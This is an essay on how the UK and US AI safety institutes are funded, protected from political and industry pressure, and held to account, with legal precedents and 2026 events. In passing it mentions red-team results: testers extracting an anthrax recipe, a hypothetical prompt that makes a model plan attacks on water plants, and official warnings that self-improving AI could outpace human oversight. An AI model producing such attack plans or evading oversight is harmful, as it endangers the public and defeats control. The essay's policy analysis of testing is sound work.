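Employing a specialist costs much more than the salary. The UK institute's £66 million budget comes to about £660,000, or roughly $900,000, for each of its 100 or so technical staff. This overstates the cost of adding another person, because the budget also pays for policy staff, computing and other expenses. The US center's $15 million comes to about $500,000 per person if it has about 30 staff. That estimate fits Transformer's report that the UK institute has more than three times as many.

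| Yearly money | Specialists at $500,000 each | Specialists at $900,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20 | 11 |
| $20 million | 40 | 22 |
| $100 million | 200 | 111 |

With $20 million, the center could keep roughly its present staff without the loan and add a few people. It would need about $100 million to employ as many specialists as the UK institute, assuming British costs. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and estimated that the center needs $100 million. MeriTalk reports that the draft act he wrote with Representative Lori Trahan would authorize that sum for three years.

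Transformer attributes the lower figure in the House bill to a rule that bars such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million but withdrew it. Brian Babin, who chairs the committee considering the bill, supported an increase but did not want it to endanger the bill's progress. By voice vote, the committee then gave the center another duty, to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development. This partly fills the bill's gap on models that help build their successors. The assessment alone could easily occupy a few specialists full-time.

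The cap of 15 experts on higher pay rates would matter more as the budget grew. Those places would cover more than a third of the specialists if the center had 40, but fewer than one in ten if it had 200. The center would have to fill the other posts with people willing to accept ordinary federal pay. An act that authorized $100 million but kept the cap could leave the center with money for computers and contractors but too few experienced staff to direct the work.

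## Independence from ministers and from companies

An institute with enough money and staff can still fail if a minister decides what it finds or whether anyone can read its findings. A government can influence an institute in five main ways, and at least one existing body has statutory protection against each.

| What a government can do | Defence in a statute | Body that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose or dismiss the head | Fixed term, with legislators' consent to a dismissal | UK Office for Budget Responsibility |
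| Tell the institute what to conclude | Ban on directions about the content of its work | UK Climate Change Committee |
| Hold back its reports | Right to publish without approval | US Energy Information Administration |
| Change whom it answers to | Separate legal body with its own board | UK Statistics Authority |
| Cut its budget | Budget request goes to legislators, not to a minister | UK National Audit Office |

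The US center is not known to have any of these defences. In 2026 the Trump administration replaced its head, stopped its reports and reportedly changed who its staff answer to.

### The US center in 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center, but he was gone within days. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), which relies on unnamed sources, instead reports that the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. No official has confirmed the White House's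 role on the record.

The description of the testing agreements disappeared from the department's website in May, and Transformer says the center's reports were halted in June. The Associated Press also reported the halt, and members of Congress began asking about it in August, so it is well supported. Its timing and scope are less certain, because NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* lists a July assessment of GLM-5.2 among the center's published work. The halt may have begun after June or covered only American models.

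Fall resigned about three months after he took over. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure to MeriTalk, but NDTV noted that the administration gave no reason.

The report about the White House has the weakest sourcing. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, wrote that officials at the center had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which it did not identify. A month earlier President Trump had announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy, whose leaders report to him and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. That force is an obvious candidate for the unidentified office, but nobody has publicly confirmed a link.

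Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. This is not known to have happened, but outsiders have little chance of finding out now that the reports have stopped.

### Protecting the head

A fixed term offers little protection on its own. The US Commissioner of Labor Statistics has a four-year term set by law, but President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer from the post in August 2025, about a year and a half into her term and within hours of a weak jobs report.

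Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances, has a stronger rule on appointing and dismissing its chair. George Osborne, then chancellor, set up the OBR in May 2010 without an act of Parliament, much as governments set up the AI safety institutes. Within weeks, Labour accused it of helping the government by releasing job forecasts just before prime minister's questions. Parliament gave it a statute in 2011, and the chancellor now needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the chair. The governing party usually has a majority on that committee, so a determined chancellor might get consent, but the MPs would have to defend their decision in public.

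A similar rule might have kept Burns in his job, or at least forced the administration to explain itself. It would not have helped if Fall wanted to leave. It also does not remove every kind of pressure to resign. Richard Hughes, the OBR's chair, stepped down in December 2025 after the office accidentally released its Budget forecast early, and the Treasury Committee had no say in his resignation.

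Ministers can also leave a post empty. The Climate Change Committee had only an interim chair for about two years after Lord Deben left in June 2023. An act could set a deadline for filling a vacancy, or let a deputy take over with full powers and the same protection from dismissal. Letting a deputy take over would be more reliable, since a minister can miss a deadline.

### Protecting the findings

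Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the governments of the United Kingdom, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland may jointly direct the Climate Change Committee on how it carries out its functions, but not on the content of its advice or reports. This arrangement would suit an AI safety institute better than a complete ban on directions. A minister who learns that a new model can break into hospital networks has a good reason to direct the institute to test it first, but no good reason to tell the testers what to conclude.

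Whoever chooses the questions a body studies can still influence its conclusions. The OBR has "complete discretion" in how it does its work, but its act bars it from examining what would happen under policies other than the government's. That keeps it out of election campaigns. A similar limit on an AI safety institute, such as confining it to the risks of models already on sale, could keep it away from the most awkward subjects even if nobody changed its findings.

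The best model for independent publication is the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). It is part of the Department of Energy, and the president can dismiss its head at will. But since 1977, the law has allowed the head to issue statistical and forecasting reports without any other official's approval of their substance. Congress could include the same provision in a bill about the US center without moving the center out of NIST. This right is useful only if the agency has enough staff to write the reports. In spring 2025, the EIA lost about 100 of its roughly 350 staff and cancelled that year's international outlook.

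Drafters also have to decide who controls the timing of the institute's reports. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then chancellor, announced £45 billion of tax cuts without an OBR forecast. The OBR had given him a draft on his first day in office and offered to update it, but the 2011 act let the chancellor choose the dates. Lenders to the government were alarmed, partly because the forecast was missing. Parliament changed the law in 2024, and the OBR can now report on major measures even if the chancellor hasn't asked. An AI safety institute would need the same freedom, because an assessment that arrives three months after a model's release is little help to anyone deciding whether to use the model.

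An unlimited right to publish would be dangerous, since a full account of a test might include instructions for producing anthrax. An act could let the director remove such details and let a minister withhold more only on stated national security grounds. The minister should also have to disclose that a report exists. Otherwise ministers could use the exception to withhold most reports, because almost any finding about a powerful model relates to national security in some way.

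### Protecting the reporting line and the budget

Britain's Office for National Statistics once answered to Treasury ministers, who had an interest in its figures. A 2007 act placed it under the UK Statistics Authority, a separate body with its own board that reports to Parliament. A minister can't move that body into another department by memo, as they could a unit of their own staff. But independence has not guaranteed good statistics. In October 2023 the office had to suspend its main employment figures because too few people were answering the survey.

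A rule about formal reporting lines would do less about the informal ones that the Associated Press described. An act could state that the US center's director answers only to the head of NIST, but it could not stop White House aides from calling the director. A director with secure tenure and a right to publish could safely ignore such calls. Without those protections, it makes little difference whom the director formally reports to.

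The National Audit Office has the strongest budget protection in Britain. It sends its budget request to a commission of MPs rather than to the Treasury, because it audits the Treasury and every other department. An AI safety institute mostly examines companies, so it has a weaker claim to the same arrangement. A published multi-year budget, which the Office for Budget Responsibility has had, would probably be enough.

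### What American law allows after Trump v. Slaughter

Most of these defences could work in the United States, but removal protection may no longer be available there. The Constitution gives "the executive power" to the president, and judges have disagreed for a century about whether Congress can make officials hard for the president to dismiss.

In *Myers* (1926) the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before a president dismissed a postmaster. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), it let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, from dismissal at will. The Court reasoned that the commission's work was mainly legislative and judicial, so its members did not have to answer to the president. Congress later gave the leaders of dozens of other agencies the same protection.

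In March 2025 Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners without giving any of the reasons the law required. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling almost everything that remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. The commission makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and the majority held that officials who exercise such powers must be removable at will. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history, a reason that would not protect an AI center.

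The ruling leaves some room for bodies that only investigate and inform. The court declined to define executive power and cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The US center makes no rules, decides no cases and sues nobody, so Congress could argue that it may still protect the director.

That argument is not strong, because *Buckley* described work that helps Congress legislate, whereas the center belongs to a department and mostly serves the executive. The Chemical Safety Board is a similar body that investigates industrial accidents and can't fine anyone, yet the dissenting opinion lists it among the agencies whose protection is now in doubt, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026).

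A power to compel companies would weaken the argument further. The majority wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Forcing a company to hand over an unreleased model looks very much like that. Parliament could give a British institute both this power and a head protected from dismissal, but Congress may have to choose between them for an American one.

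The director's rank might also affect whether Congress can protect them from removal. The Commerce Department, not the president, chooses the center's head, who may count in American law as an "inferior officer", meaning an official whom a more senior official supervises. The Supreme Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of some inferior officers. The Court did not directly address such officers in *Slaughter*, so those rulings still stand, but the Congressional Research Service thinks the decision's reasoning puts them in question. A new law restricting the director's removal would therefore risk a lawsuit.

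Congress has safer options. It could require the Senate to confirm the director, which would make a president think harder before creating a vacancy, although the post might then stay empty for longer. It could also require the institute to publish each assessment within, say, 60 days. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court has never questioned the general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies, and this duty would probably count as one. It would bind acting and permanent directors alike. A president could still dismiss a director for obeying it, but the successor would have the same duty.

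### Does independence on paper work in practice?

Political scientists have tested whether legal protection makes agencies more independent in practice, mostly by studying European regulators. The largest of these studies, Hanretty and Koop's *Shall the law set them free?* (2012), covers 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries. Hanretty and Koop first scored how independent each agency was on paper, using items such as the length of the head's term and the permitted grounds for dismissal.

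Independence in practice is harder to observe, so Hanretty and Koop inferred it from the careers of 321 agency heads. One measure was turnover, calculated as one divided by the average number of years a head stayed. An agency whose heads stayed five years on average would score 0.2, close to the mean of 0.19. The other was the share of changes of government followed by a change of agency head within six months, which averaged 9 per cent. They put both measures on a common scale, averaged them, and treated high scores as a sign of political interference.

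They found that agencies with stronger statutes were more independent in practice, but that the effect was "only modest". An increase of one standard deviation in legal independence, a typical gap between two agencies, raised practical independence by around 0.2 on a scale whose standard deviation was 0.82. An equivalent increase in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had roughly twice the effect. They calculated that for Greece's financial regulator to become as independent as Germany's, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator one of the strongest statutes in the sample.

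Even the modest effect is uncertain. The simple correlation between law and practice was only 0.03, and the link appeared only after Hanretty and Koop allowed for other differences, including the rule of law and the number of parties whose agreement a government needs. When they counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the effect of the law was no longer statistically significant. A head who stays a long time may also be obedient rather than independent, although they checked the longest-serving heads and found few signs of that.

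Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, find less evidence that legal independence leads to independence in practice. They compare only 16 regulators but measure practice more directly, using indicators such as how often officials meet politicians and how much politicians influence the budget. Legal independence explained about 5 per cent of the variation in practical independence. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent than their statutes suggested, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator were less so. The estimated effect was positive (0.37, with a standard error of 0.43), but with so few cases it is compatible with either no effect or a large one. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

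Differences between countries may explain the near-zero correlation. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, proposed that governments give agencies independence when they need to make their promises believable, or when they fear that their successors will undo their policies. If so, the strongest statutes may appear where people trust politicians least, and a weak record in practice would partly reflect the country rather than the statute. In Gilardi and Maggetti's chapter, regulators in Italy score far higher on paper than those in Germany, which loosely fits this explanation.

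None of these agencies tests AI models, and most have powers over companies that an institute lacks. Still, the findings suggest that a good statute would probably help the UK institute somewhat but would not fully protect it. British courts and officials generally respect the law, which makes legal protection more likely to hold. But a British government usually has a majority in Parliament and needs few others to agree, and Hanretty and Koop found that agencies are more exposed under such governments.

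### The case for staying close to the prime minister

The UK institute has had almost none of these legal protections and has still been more influential than its American counterpart. Until the end of September 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Transformer reports that the institute's work feeds into regulators' decisions and that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. In September 2025, the institute took an interim director from GCHQ, the communications intelligence service. Opponents of a separate body argue that such links would weaken if the institute moved out of government, and that a minister in a crisis will call someone they already know.

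The American experience partly supports them. The center sat two levels below the Commerce Secretary, and officials largely decided what would happen to Anthropic's models in June without it. The following month the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate software flaw reporting across the government, and the center was not among the named participants, according to NDTV. Some people told the Associated Press that moving closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. That may be true, but the UK institute has been able to publish its findings while working closely with Downing Street, and the US center has apparently lost that ability.

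Leung's departure from both jobs shows how easily a personal link can be lost. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she was stepping back for personal reasons, would become the institute's vice-chair and would advise a government AI taskforce on security. It promised a new adviser to the prime minister "in due course", but nothing requires that person to come from the institute. A later prime minister could also choose an adviser who thinks the institute's warnings are exaggerated.

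A body at some distance from ministers can also have influence if ministers have to take its work into account. Chancellors now build their budgets around the Office for Budget Responsibility's forecasts, and British governments set the first six of the UK's five-year emissions limits at the levels the Climate Change Committee recommended. In both cases an act gave the body's work a fixed place in the government's decisions. AI policy has no regular event like a budget, so an institute's advice would be easier to ignore.

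Parliament could keep the institute inside the science department and protect only the director's tenure, the content of assessments and the right to publish them. The institute's staff would still meet ministers every week. Ministers who can't stop a report may be slower to ask for one, or may ask for advice by telephone so that there is nothing to publish. The protections still seem worthwhile because they would let the institute warn the public even if ministers consulted it less often, rather than depend entirely on ministers' willingness to listen.

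### Dependence on companies

Reducing ministers' control over an institute can give companies more control over it. Hanretty and Koop discuss Maggetti's idea that regulators who keep their distance from politicians may rely more on the firms they regulate, and quote his remark that an agency "cannot be a servant of two masters". The same could happen to the UK institute. Developers give it access to their models partly because they want good relations with the British government. If the institute became more distant from government and had no power to compel access, that incentive would weaken, and it would have to rely more on the companies' goodwill.

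The most obvious danger is that a company will withdraw access from testers who embarrass it, and this can influence them even if the company makes no threat. Suppose the institute finds a serious flaw four days before a launch, and publishing it would delay the product. The staff know that the same company will decide in a few months whether to show them its next model, so they might describe the flaw in milder terms or delay publishing it without being asked. No public evidence shows that this has happened at the UK institute, but such self-restraint would leave few traces.

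Companies can also take their models to other evaluators. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted private firms that evaluate their safety practices, but the companies can limit these firms' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press notes. If an institute became known for harsh reports, developers might choose a private evaluator instead and still describe their models as independently tested. A legal right of access would remove most of the resulting pressure on the institute to soften its reports.

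Some secrecy is justified, but confidentiality terms that let a company decide when the danger has passed also let it suppress the finding. Software security offers a useful compromise. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then discloses it whether or not the maker has finished. An AI safety institute could set a similar deadline for publishing a summary of each serious finding, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The deadline would need exceptions, because a flaw in a model can be harder to repair than one in ordinary software. An act could require the deadline in every access agreement, so that the institute would not have to negotiate it with companies that can refuse.

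Staff move between institutes and developers because few other employers teach the skills. Paul Christiano, who leads the US center's work on AI safety, used to run a research team at OpenAI, and Leung worked there before she joined the UK institute. These people know how the models work and where a company might cut corners. They may also have friends at the company, own shares in it, or hope to return. Gilardi and Maggetti count frequent moves like these as a sign that a regulator is less independent of its industry.

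American law already covers part of the problem by making it a crime for federal employees to participate in official decisions that affect their own financial interests, including shares in a company they are testing. In Britain, officials must declare such interests, and a department can make a departing official wait before starting a related job, for up to two years in the most senior cases. The British rules are conditions of employment, not an act of Parliament, and are hard to enforce once somebody has left.

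A strict ban on returning to industry would do more harm than good, because few researchers would accept government pay on those terms. Narrower rules would do less harm. Staff could be required to sell their shares in developers before they start, stay out of tests of a former employer's models for a year, and tell their manager as soon as they begin talking to a company about a job. Even these rules could leave a small institute short of testers. If ten of its 30 specialists came from the same developer, it would have to test that developer's next model with the other 20.

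Clear rules would protect directors as well as the public. If the reports about Burns are right, the White House treated his time at Anthropic as a reason to remove him. A former employer is a legitimate concern when the center has to test that employer's models. But no published rule is known to have said what someone with his background had to do, so officials could treat the connection as harmless when they chose him and as disqualifying a few days later. An act that required him to stay out of Anthropic's tests for a year would have dealt with the conflict of interest and made it harder to use as an excuse.

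## Accountability to legislatures, courts and the public

Rules that stop a minister from steering an institute also weaken the usual way of holding it to account, because a minister can't fairly answer to Parliament for findings they are forbidden to influence. Someone therefore has to be able to question the institute directly. The British and American institutes have no rules preventing such steering and are still held to account mainly through the politicians who oversee them. In 2026, legislators in both countries found that they could ask about the institutes' work but could rarely insist on an answer.

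### Who answers for an institute without a statute

When ministers founded the UK institute in 2023, they wrote in a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology policy paper that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI systems. No act sets rules for this, so the institute is accountable in the same way as any other unit of a department. MPs and peers put questions to the minister, who has to reply but decides how much to say. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle promised in February 2025 to keep both Houses updated on the institute's work, but his successors could drop that promise without breaking any law.

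Select committees, the groups of MPs who examine each department, can also question the institute's staff. But under the Cabinet Office guidance known as the Osmotherly rules, civil servants who give evidence speak on behalf of their ministers and follow their directions. The institute's director therefore can't tell a committee that the minister is wrong, whereas the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility can, because that is a statutory office.

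The ordinary audit of the science department by the National Audit Office and the Public Accounts Committee also covers the institute, and it can be detailed. According to a summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), the department's most senior official reported in May 2026 on progress on six recommendations about the government's own use of AI, and most of the deadlines had slipped from early 2026 to the autumn or later. But the institute costs £66 million a year, a small item for auditors who cover the whole of government, and they are not known to have published a study of it.

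Anyone can ask for the institute's records, because the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers the department it belongs to. The department normally has 20 working days to reply. It can withhold policy advice, commercial secrets, information that a company gave in confidence and anything that would endanger national security. It also doesn't have to release material that came from the intelligence agencies. A report on an unreleased model could fall under several of these exemptions. American law has similar exemptions, and in a 2019 case about supermarkets' food-stamp sales, the Supreme Court made it easier for agencies to withhold business information that a company normally keeps private.

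People who request government documents often receive them with parts removed. When Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released emails on AI policy, officials removed names and some whole passages, citing the exemption for internal deliberations among other grounds.

### A British committee asks for a meeting

In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee was finishing an inquiry into AI and work. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, and two other ministers gave evidence on 8 July (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). The committee had also asked to meet the institute. On 7 September, Byrne complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). The institute had then offered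 a date when MPs would be away.

The institute was more forthcoming about access. De Zoete told MPs more than the prime minister did when he confirmed the missed test of Mythos 5.1 in a letter to Liam Byrne that month. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Andy Burnham in the Commons about reports that Anthropic had withheld the model, Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep the country safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. However, the passages of de Zoete's letter that ITPro quoted explain the missed test only by repeating what Anthropic had said about who had the model. No known rule required de Zoete to tell MPs even that, or requires him to tell them if the institute misses another test.

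The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was also asking about AI safety at the time. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), its chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, and whether voluntary commitments from companies were still enough. She gave him two weeks to reply and said she intended to publish the answer. This pressure is useful, but it depends on the chair knowing what to ask. Neither committee's chair could have asked about a model that the institute had failed to get if no newspaper had reported it.

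### Congress asks about the missing reports

On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Khanna (2026) asked for "specific justifications" for removing two directors of the US center, deleting the description of its testing agreements and blocking its assessments. He wanted a reply by 1 September.

Congressional pressure was weaker than the Associated Press implied when it described this period as the time when Congress started asking questions. Khanna belongs to the minority party in the House, and the majority normally controls the power to summon witnesses and documents. Before Khanna, the Republican senator Ted Budd had asked two White House officials on 26 June to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In November the Associated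 Press found that the center was still not publishing its research, and the White House did not respond to the news agency's specific questions.

Khanna's letter also suggests that the halt was not complete. In July the American and British institutes released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna wrote that material on propaganda and censorship had disappeared from the center's work on Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the center to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". That wording let officials stop without defying the plan, as would an act that allowed the center to publish but did not require it.

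Some findings may never reach the center's website. Budd pointed out that in June 2026 the president ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber defence agency to build a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. A hospital choosing a model could not ask to see them, though members of Congress with the right clearance presumably could.

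### The warning of 29 November

On 29 November 2026 the UK institute's two directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham about companies' growing use of AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that they were "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* adds that they thought signs of AI improving itself without human involvement might appear only after the process had begun.

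The warning rests partly on evidence that outsiders can't check. Many of the figures came from the developers' internal assessments, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter. The directors also wrote that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments may learn too late what those models can do.

On 30 November, Burnham quoted the conclusion to the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. The letter appeared that afternoon. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* states that he had "asked the AI Security Institute to publish" it, and the government's page for the AI Security Institute (2026) letter names his office as the publisher. The directors had addressed the letter to him, and no known law required its release.

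This is good evidence that publication was his choice, although it doesn't show that the directors would have kept quiet without his request. Publication also suited him, since he was about to make AI safety the main theme of Britain's G20 presidency. A prime minister embarrassed by the same letter could have withheld it. Anyone requesting it under the Freedom of Information Act would first have had to guess that it existed, and officials could then have argued that it was policy advice.

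### What a statute could add

An annual report would add little by itself, because the UK institute already publishes a lot. It released its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said the report was "becoming a regular publication". An act could specify what such a report must contain. If the institute had to list the major models it had not been able to test before release, MPs would have learned about Mythos 5.1 from the institute rather than from a newspaper.

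An act could also require the government to reply to the institute. The Climate Change Committee has to report to Parliament on progress by 30 June each year, and ministers have to respond by 15 October, even if they reject its advice. A similar rule would have obliged Burnham's government, or a less interested one, to state what it would do about a warning like the one of 29 November. Urgent warnings would need a much shorter deadline, perhaps 30 days.

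A right to publish, such as the US Energy Information Administration has, helps a director who wants to release a finding but fears the minister. It doesn't help when the director would rather avoid a quarrel with a company. A duty to publish covers both cases, provided the act defines which findings it applies to and sets a deadline for publishing them.

Auditing the institute's performance would be harder than auditing its accounts. The National Audit Office can examine how well a body uses its money but is not allowed to question the merits of the policy it carries out. The office would also need a measure of performance, and counting the flaws that testers find would reward them for reporting trivial ones. A better method would be to review each serious incident of the past two years and check whether the institute had tested the model involved, looked for that danger and warned anybody.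 Auditors would need access to confidential test results, which an act could give them.

Rules on confidential information would protect companies and make sharing easier. The Communications Act 2003 makes it a crime for Ofcom staff to disclose certain information about a business without its consent, except for listed purposes. An act for the UK institute could do the same and list permitted recipients, including the National Cyber Security Centre, other regulators and the institutes of allied countries. American federal employees already risk prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act if they reveal a company's secrets without authority.

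Legislation can also make a body less open. When Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2022, it exempted the agency from the Freedom of Information Act, largely to spare a small staff the paperwork. In 2026 the agency's chair, Matt Clifford, accepted what Onwurah called a global lobbying role at Anthropic and at first intended to keep both posts. She asked how the government had assessed the conflict of interest. Byrne asked ministers to publish the assessment, and complained that they had not told his committee directly when Clifford resigned. Unless a separate AI safety institute were added to the Freedom of Information Act's list of public bodies, it could become harder to question than the present unit inside a department.

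### Taking a finding to court

In Britain a company can already ask a judge to review how a public body reached a decision, but it must apply promptly, and within three months at the latest. The judge asks whether the body acted within its powers, followed a fair procedure and reached a conclusion that a reasonable body could reach. Judges do not repeat the scientific work, so a company whose only objection was that it disagreed with the institute's tests would probably lose.

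A company challenging the institute in court would have a better chance if the institute had published a damaging finding without letting the company respond. *Re Pergamon Press* (1970), a Court of Appeal case, concerned government inspectors investigating a company run by the publisher Robert Maxwell. Their report would not decide anyone's legal rights, but it could ruin reputations. The court held that the inspectors had to tell people the substance of any criticism and give them a fair chance to answer it. British inquiries still send draft criticisms to the people concerned. Lawyers call this practice Maxwellisation, and it can add months to a report.

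An act could replace this loose requirement with a fixed one, for example by making the institute send the company its draft, allow five working days for comments, and publish the company's reply beside the finding. It could also let people outside the company enforce a duty to publish. Today, a patients' group would have little chance in court if it argued that the institute should have published a test of a medical chatbot. If an act required publication within 60 days, the group could ask a judge to order it once the deadline had passed.

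American courts are less willing to review a finding that has no legal effect. In 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that secondhand smoke causes cancer. Tobacco companies persuaded a district judge to strike down much of the report, but in 2002 an appeals court dismissed the case because the report imposed no obligations on anyone and so was not the kind of final decision that courts may review under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A developer that objected to a report by the US center would probably meet the same obstacle. If Congress wants developers to be able to answer a mistaken finding, it will have to write a right of reply into the act.

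### Why more power brings more procedure

An institute that only advises can work quickly because its conclusions bind nobody. Once it can compel or penalise companies, a company may lose money or a product because of the institute's mistake, and courts and legislators expect the institute to give reasons and allow an appeal. For example, before the European Commission fines a developer under the AI Act, it has to send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's side. Such steps can take months, whereas testers may have a model for only a few days.

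In British health and safety law, whether a notice stays in force during an appeal depends largely on how urgent the danger is. An inspector who finds a dangerous machine can issue a prohibition notice, which can take effect at once. The employer has 21 days to appeal to a tribunal, but the notice normally stays in force in the meantime. For less urgent faults the inspector issues an improvement notice, which is suspended if the employer appeals. A law on AI testing could similarly keep a demand to examine a model in force during an appeal, since otherwise a company could delay until the release date had passed, while a fine would not be due until the appeal was over.

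Legislatures don't always attach this kind of procedure to a power. In June, the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with immediate effect, citing a security concern it did not disclose, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). It then negotiated with Anthropic for eighteen days outside public view before lifting the last of the controls.

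Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic also could not easily have challenged the order in court, because the 2018 export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules on judicial review.

The order's speed would have been valuable if the danger had been grave, but nobody outside the negotiation could judge whether the danger justified the order. By September, groups on the left and the right were complaining of a lack of accountability and jointly asking the administration to release its unpublished AI security framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). An act could have allowed the same speed while requiring the department to give Anthropic its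 reasons within a few days, and to send them in confidence to a committee of Congress.

### A hypothetical: a flaw found four days before release

In an invented example, a developer has let the UK institute test a model it plans to release on Monday. On Thursday a tester finds a prompt that reliably makes the model plan attacks on the control systems of water-treatment plants. The developer's engineers think a proper repair will take three weeks.

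Under today's informal arrangements, the testers tell the developer what they find, which is normal practice. According to NIST, the American institute planned to give the same kind of feedback when it signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Officials would almost certainly warn the minister and the National Cyber Security Centre as well, but no statute requires the institute to do so. Parliament and the water companies find out only if someone decides to tell them.

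The developer can choose whether the documents it publishes with the model mention the flaw. The institute could publish its own account if its access agreement and the minister allowed it, but it would risk losing access to the next model. The developer can dispute the finding by telephone on Friday, add a quick filter on Saturday and release the model on Monday, without anyone needing to challenge the finding in court. If an MP later asks what the institute found, the minister can decline to comment on individual models.

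Now suppose an act had imposed the duties described above but had given nobody the power to stop a release. The same four days would go roughly like this:

1. **Thursday.** The institute has to tell the developer at once, with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. It has 24 hours to tell the minister and the National Cyber Security Centre, which may warn the water companies in confidence.
2. **Friday and Saturday.** The developer has 48 hours to answer. It might show that the plan relies on equipment no British plant uses, in which case the testers would have to revise the finding.
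3. **Sunday.** The director confirms or withdraws the finding and gives written reasons. The developer can ask a High Court judge for an urgent order against publication, but it would have to show that the institute had acted unlawfully or unfairly.
4. **Monday.** The developer may still release the model. If it does, the institute publishes a short notice that it has reported a serious flaw and that the developer has not yet repaired it. The notice names the model but not the method.
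5. **Within 90 days.** The institute publishes a summary of the flaw, the developer's reply and the state of the repair. If the minister blocks any part of it on national security grounds, Parliament has to be told that they have done so.

The developer would probably postpone the release, because few customers would want to buy a model on the day such a notice appeared. The act would therefore have much of the effect of a power to block releases without giving the institute that power. The 48-hour right of reply is essential because a mistaken notice could cost the developer millions of pounds, and a correction two weeks later would not bring the customers back.

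If the act also let a regulator stop the release, the regulator would need its own reasons, and its decision would need to be open to appeal. It could issue a three-week order on Sunday, with a tribunal hearing in the first few days. An indefinite order would need much stronger evidence than testers are likely to have after one weekend.

### The danger of helping attackers

The main objection to a duty to publish is that the institute's best findings are also instructions for misuse. The AI Security Institute states on its website that it can't publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, published in The New York Times, reports that the institute's testers extracted an anthrax recipe from a model while a reporter watched, and the newspaper agreed not to name the model. Attackers would know where to look even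 if the institute disclosed only that a flaw exists.

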